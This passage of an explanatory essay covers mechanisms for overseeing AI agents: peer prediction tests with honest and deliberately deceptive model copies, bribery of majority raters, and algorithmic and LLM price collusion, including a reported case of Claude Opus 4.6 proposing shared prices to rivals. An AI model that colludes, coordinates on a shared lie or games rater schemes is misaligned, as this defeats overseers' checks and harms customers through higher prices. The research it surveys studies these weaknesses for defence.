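Neither the scores nor the choice of pairs used the correct answers. Asking a model to grade the answers directly worked less well than using the small expert, even when the grader had 7 billion parameters. The repaired model was still less accurate than the original.

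### Smaller experts did better

In separate tests, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give convincing false answers. A direct grader did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still separated honest copies from deceptive ones when the copies were over 100 times the expert's size. The trend also appeared with participants from different model families and with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

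Another comparison measured how well each method's scores correlated with the correctness of answers from participating models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of zero means that the scores don't indicate whether answers are correct.

| Size of expert or grader, parameters | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
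| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong, while the scores vary continuously. The researchers suggest that a strong expert can answer correctly without the participants and so gains little from them, whereas a weak one depends on them. This explains why a strong expert's scores might become uninformative, but not why the 7-billion-parameter expert tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

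The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to find out whether a particular expert works for her subject. She would also have to assume that it works equally well on the questions she needs it for, which nobody can check.

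### Which assumptions the experiment met

The theory assumes that participants answer separately, which they did, and that the expert is honest. Instead of paying an expert to report probabilities, the researchers measured the probabilities that a small, unmodified model gave to each answer, which is a reasonable substitute.

Nothing suggests that the shared-prior assumption held. SmolLM-135M and a model sixty times its size have learned very different things, and the smaller one is far from an ideal statistical reasoner. A second theorem allows different priors if there are many participants and experts, all from one population whose beliefs don't differ too much. The repair experiment had only one expert, so that theorem doesn't cover it either. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues call the assumptions behind peer prediction "rather strong".

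The theorems also cover only the case where one participant lies and the rest are honest. In a test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored above them. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a copy generally scored higher by being honest, even when most of the others were deceptive.

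This limitation is serious if the participants share parameters, because an update that makes one deceptive makes them all deceptive. The copies in these tests followed instructions to be honest or to lie, so the results don't show whether copies would settle on a shared lie to raise their scores.

For the same reason, the tests of deception didn't measure a response to incentives. In the repair experiment, the researchers fixed the pairs of answers before training, so the model couldn't search for new ways to score well. The result is evidence that the scores favoured true answers among those the participants happened to give. It is weaker evidence for Qiu and colleagues' interpretation, which is that the method withstands optimisation.

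Another problem is knowledge that only one participant has. If what Alice knows doesn't help predict the others' answers, she earns nothing by reporting it. The slides propose using large, varied groups so that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows, but describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution. The problem is especially relevant to overseeing a model with far more knowledge than its peers.

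### Setting opposed biases against each other

Bergemann and colleagues also show how one agent's actions can correct another's. Two agents see the state $\theta$, and the human wants each to choose an action equal to $\theta$. As in the example of capped software changes, each agent has a bias, so agent 1 aims for $\theta+b_1$ and agent 2 for $\theta+b_2$. The human doesn't know either bias.

If she does know that the biases are equal and opposite, she can fine both agents for disagreeing. If $\theta$ is 5 and the biases are 2 and −2, the agents would choose 7 and 3 without a fine. With a fine of 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions, they choose 5.2 and 4.8. Raising the multiplier to 49.5 brings them to 5.02 and 4.98.

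The general result requires a known curve $b_2=f(b_1)$ that passes through the origin and always slopes down, so that the agents' biases point in opposite directions. The designer can then work out both biases from the gap between the actions, and the rewards correct for each agent's bias. For example, if agent 2's bias is always twice agent 1's in the opposite direction, she fines agent 2 roughly twice as heavily. Each pair of biases has only one equilibrium, so the useless equilibria of the peer-prediction example don't arise. She can bring the actions as close to $\theta$ as she likes.

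Larger fines make that equilibrium harder to reach by trial and error. If each agent repeatedly gives its best reply to the other's last action, the agents close about 18% of the remaining distance each round with a multiplier of 4.5, but only 2% with a multiplier of 49.5.

The guarantee also fails if the designer is wrong about how the biases are related. Suppose the biases are actually 2 and 1, but she uses the 4.5 fine intended for opposite biases. The agents choose 6.55 and 6.45. They disagree less than they did when the mechanism worked, but both are about 1.5 too high, so she would be wrong to treat their agreement as a good sign. Two copies of one model would probably have the same bias. If that bias were 2, both would choose 7 and pay no fine.

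Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases don't lie on a known curve. A developer could try to create a suitable pair by training one model to be too cautious and another to be too bold. She would still have to check how the two biases are related in the situations where she plans to use the models.

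## Collusion and payments from outside the rules

Agents can defeat a mechanism by making a deal its rules don't cover. In the painting auction, the bidders value the painting at 10, 8 and 3, and the first bidder gains 2 if everyone bids honestly. If the second bidder stays away, the price falls from 8 to 3 and the first bidder gains 7. The extra 5 comes out of the auctioneer's revenue. If the first bidder pays the second 2.5, each ends up 2.5 better off.

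Bidding 8 is still the second bidder's dominant strategy within the auction, but it earns them nothing, so any payment for staying away is better. The second-price rule also makes breaking the deal unprofitable. If the second bidder takes the money and bids anyway, the first is still bidding 10, so the second can win only by paying 10 for a painting worth 8 to them. If the winner instead paid their own bid, the first bidder would have to bid just over 3 to profit from the deal. The second could then bid 4, win the painting and gain 4. A rule that makes honesty best for each bidder alone can therefore make collusion easier to sustain.

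Economists call bidders with such a deal a *bidding ring*. Rings have their own incentive problems, since someone who values the painting at 1 could claim to value it at 8 and ask for money to stay away. Some rings address this by first holding a private auction among their members.

Bidders can collude without talking to each other. In 1999, Germany sold ten blocks of mobile-phone spectrum in a rising auction where each new bid on a block had to be at least 10% above the last. Paul Klemperer's *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002) describes how Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives 20, and Mannesmann's main rival, T-Mobil, took the bids as an offer to split the blocks evenly at 20 million. T-Mobil bid 20 million on the cheaper five and left the others alone, and the auction ended after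 two rounds. Seeing prices rise helps bidders find their best strategy, but it also lets them signal to each other.

### Promises that cost nothing

The money for a side agreement can also come from an outsider. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. She can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do. The paper assumes she can see the agents' actions and that the agents believe she will pay.

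In their example, two agents each choose a fast or a slow service. An agent who uses a service alone gets a value of 6 from the fast one or 4 from the slow one. If both agents choose the same service, each gets half its value. The outsider wants the first agent to choose the fast service and the second to choose the slow one. She promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose fast, and the second agent 10 if both choose slow.

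| | Second agent chooses fast | Second agent chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses fast | 3 + 10 for the first, 3 for the second | 6 for the first, 4 for the second |
| First agent chooses slow | 4 for the first, 6 for the second | 2 for the first, 2 + 10 for the second |

Fast is now dominant for the first agent and slow for the second. They make those choices, and neither promise falls due.

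Write $z$ for the behaviour that the outsider wants from everyone, $z_{-i}$ for the part that concerns agents other than $i$, and $U_i$ for agent $i$'s payoff without her promises. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the least she has to pay to make $z$ dominant is

$$\sum_i\max_{x_i}\bigl[U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\bigr],$$

where $x_i$ ranges over everything agent $i$ could do. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by departing from the plan alone. The total is zero exactly when the plan is already an equilibrium, so an outsider whose promises agents believe can bring about any equilibrium for free, including a bad one.

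The painting auction has such an equilibrium, in which the third bidder bids 20 and the others bid 0. Suppose an outsider promises the first bidder 11 for bidding 0, payable only if another bidder departs from this plan. If another bidder does, the first bidder gets at least 11 by bidding 0, which is more than they could gain by winning the painting. If the others follow the plan, the first bidder can't gain by bidding more, because they would have to pay 20 to win. Similar promises of 9 to the second bidder and 21 to the third make following the plan a dominant strategy for everyone, so honest bidding is no longer dominant. The bidder who values the painting least then gets it for free, and the outsider pays nothing.

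Private information limits what an outsider can achieve by paying agents. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which the outsider wants an agent's action to depend on a signal that only the agent sees. No payment is large enough, because she can reward only the action and can't tell which signal led to it. But an outsider who wants every reviewer to approve everything doesn't need to know what the reviewers have seen.

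### Bribing a majority

In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a bribe of this kind and credits the idea to Andrew Miller. The bribe targets SchellingCoin, a proposed system that relies on people voting honestly about a fact because they expect others to do the same.

Suppose 101 raters judge an answer, and each earns $P=10$ for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. An outsider promises $P+\varepsilon=11$ to any rater who votes wrongly and ends up in the minority.

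| | Most raters vote honestly | Most raters vote wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A rater votes honestly | 10 | 0 |
| A rater votes wrongly | 11 | 10 |

Voting wrongly pays more in both columns. A rater whose vote decides the majority earns 10 either way, so voting wrongly is never worse and is a dominant strategy. If every rater votes wrongly, the designer pays each of them 10 and the outsider pays nothing. She still needs 550 to make her promise believable, because up to 50 raters could vote wrongly and be in the minority, and she would owe each of them 11.

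Cryptocurrency makes such promises easier to believe, because a program can hold the money and release it automatically. Soóki-Tóth et al. (2025) study a setting where such bribery contracts are cheap and nobody has to trust the briber. An outsider could attack a peer-prediction scheme in the same way if uninformative reporting is an equilibrium of the scheme.

Even if the outsider does pay a bribe, it may be small compared with the harm it causes. Newman (2023) points out in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that each participant in a large group has little effect on whether an attack succeeds, and that most of the harm falls on others. Suppose each of 1,000 raters would lose 1 unit from a wrong verdict, and each thinks their own vote changes the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. Each then expects to lose only 0.001 units by voting wrongly, so bribes totalling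 little more than 1 unit could cause a total loss of 1,000.

A trained rater may not reason about promises. If it learns only from payments it has received, the outsider's offer has no immediate effect. But while most raters are honest, the occasional wrong vote earns 11 instead of 10, so training gradually makes wrong votes more common. The outsider pays only until wrong votes become the majority, so the attack is no longer free, but its cost is limited.

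A designer could counter the bribe by promising, say, 12 to anyone who votes honestly and is outvoted. Honesty still wouldn't always be the best choice, because each rater would now prefer to be in the minority. Voting wrongly pays 11 rather than 10 when most raters are honest, and voting honestly pays 12 rather than 10 when most are not. But the attack would become expensive, because somebody will usually end up in the minority and collect. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* suggests that even the plain voting scheme may be somewhat resistant to the bribe. It also mentions paying voters in a token that should lose value if the system turns out to be corrupt, so that a successful attack would hurt the voters who joined it.

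### Collusion through prices

Sellers who meet repeatedly can collude without an outsider or a contract, because each can punish the other later. Economists often study this in a market with two sellers of similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone, and each earns about 22.3 per period. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each.

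If one seller charges 1.92, the other does best in that period by charging about 1.66, which earns it about 41.2. Suppose the first seller responds by charging 1.47 from then on. The undercutter has gained about 7 once and loses about 11 in every later period. Undercutting isn't worth it if

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{41.2-33.75}{41.2-22.3}\;\approx\;0.39,$$

where $\delta$ is the weight that a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A fairly patient seller will therefore keep its price high, but only if it expects the punishment.

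Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that algorithms can learn such behaviour by trial and error in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,p)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $p$ in situation $s$. Here, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. After earning a profit of $\pi$ and reaching a new situation $s'$, the algorithm replaces its estimate with

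$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\Bigl[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\Bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. If the rival tends to respond to price cuts with cuts of its own, the last term falls, and the algorithm learns that undercutting is a bad idea. The programs couldn't send messages, and nobody told them to collude. They settled on profits that were typically 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices.

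One objection is that this takes too long, since learning typically lasted hundreds of thousands of periods. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found similar delays in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. When both sellers learned only from their own profits, their prices took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle at the competitive level. At one price change a day, that would take more than 1,600 years. Rivals can also exploit a program while it learns.

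Whether algorithms collude also depends on the market and the algorithm. Bichler and colleagues tested 28 pairings of seven standard algorithms, including each algorithm with itself, and 25 ended at competitive prices after ten million periods. But when one algorithm played against itself, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. Simple learners can therefore collude, but Calvano and colleagues' result doesn't hold in every market.

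Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software. Software that made a station more efficient would probably have helped a lone adopter too, so the pattern points to weaker competition. But the data don't show what the programs learned, or whether they used punishments.

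### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no training period in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market described above and told each to maximise long-run profit. Each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. It wasn't told that its rival was a computer, and it could communicate only by setting prices.

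Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets for 300 periods with each of two instructions. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level under both instructions. They averaged 1.69 under the second and were higher under the first, which also brought profits near the monopoly level. When the researchers repeated the first instruction with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

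To test why the agents priced as they did, Fish and colleagues reset a market to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Worry about price wars therefore affected the prices and was not just an explanation the model wrote for readers.

The punishments look weak. Under the first instruction, when a rival cut its price by 0.10, the other agent cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next period. If the rival kept the lower price, the response would grow to about 0.02. Against this response, a seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and kept it there would earn about 39 per period instead of 33.75. A sudden large cut might provoke a stronger response than this average suggests. But when the researchers paired agents with different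 instructions, the one that charged less earned more. GPT-4 may therefore have kept its price high to avoid a punishment that its rival wouldn't have delivered.

Language models can hold prices down as well as up. In repeated two-bidder auctions where the winner paid their own bid, GPT-4 agents whose instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below the item's value. Each earned an average of 11.5% of that value, compared with 0.6% for agents whose instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that models competing to sell several goods cooperated by dividing up the market, much as the two German bidders divided the spectrum.

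Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers instead of the instructions. Most of their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them how much future profit mattered, and ran each combination ten times.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
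| Two patient models, of which only one sees its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient models, with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as theory predicts. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow. Bichler and colleagues found that collusion also depends on how a seller uses its model. Agents that set a price every period using both sellers' full price history could keep prices high against copies of themselves, but agents that revised their plans only every 25 periods, from a summary of past results, moved towards competitive prices.

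### What the repairs cost

An auctioneer can make a sale collusion-proof by posting a fixed price instead of holding an auction. If she asks 7 for the painting, no deal between the bidders can lower the price. But she has to choose it in advance, and if she asks 11, nobody buys. If she asks 7 and the second bidder arrives first, they get a painting that the first bidder values more. Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline showed in 2005 that these losses are hard to avoid. When each agent's type is a single number, a mechanism in which no group can raise its combined gain by colluding must essentially offer each agent a price fixed in advance.

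The equivalent for AI agents is to reward each model for something the other models can't influence, such as the result of a trusted check of its own answer. This also makes outside bribes expensive. If each of the 101 raters earned 10 for matching such a check, an outsider would have to pay more than 1,010 to make them all vote wrongly. But designers turn to debate, auditing and peer prediction because they can't check every answer. In a zero-sum debate, the debaters can't increase their combined reward by colluding, but an outsider can still offer them more.

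Limiting communication stops collusion that relies on explicit deals. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a simulated business and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Blocking messages would have prevented that proposal, along with any useful cooperation between the agents, but it wouldn't have affected Fish and colleagues' agents, which coordinated through prices alone.

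Hiding prices goes further, but customers need to see them, and a debater needs to read its opponent's argument. Hiding them also doesn't reliably prevent collusion. When Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw its rival's prices with one that didn't, the informed agent could hold a high price while the other learned from its own profits to price just below it. Copies of one model may also choose the same lie without exchanging any information.

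The designer could instead pair agents with new partners each time and clear their memories, so that no agent can punish an earlier betrayal. This removes the threat of punishment that, in theory, keeps prices high. It also stops agents from learning from experience, and if a model had become generally reluctant to start price wars during training, that reluctance would remain.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts measures against human collusion to AI agents. One is leniency, in which competition authorities waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess. Leniency works best when there is an explicit agreement to confess, and two models that have each learned to avoid price wars may not have one.

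In Keppo and colleagues' tests of GPT-5-mini, telling the models not to collude prevented collusive pricing but overcorrected. Two patient agents' prices fell from 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it. A seller would have little reason to add such an instruction, and a regulator might not be able to verify that the seller had done so. A developer who controls all the agents could add it herself, but agents that avoid anything resembling collusion might also refuse to cooperate when she wants them to.

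Differences between sellers can reduce collusion, but they aren't enough by themselves. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices close to competitive, because the program didn't respond to the model's attempts to keep prices stable. But GPT-5-mini pairs that differed in patience or information still charged 36 and 42% above the competitive price, and a large model paired with a small one colluded almost as well as two large ones. Some of the differences that worked best also handicapped a seller, by making it short-sighted or hiding its rival's prices, and the same handicaps would make an overseer worse at its job.

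Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing a pricing agent requires examining more than its prompt and underlying model, because the history it sees and the form of its answers also affect prices. Similarly, a developer who wants an independent auditor for her model can't establish independence by buying the auditor from another company. She would have to test the two together under the conditions in which they will work.
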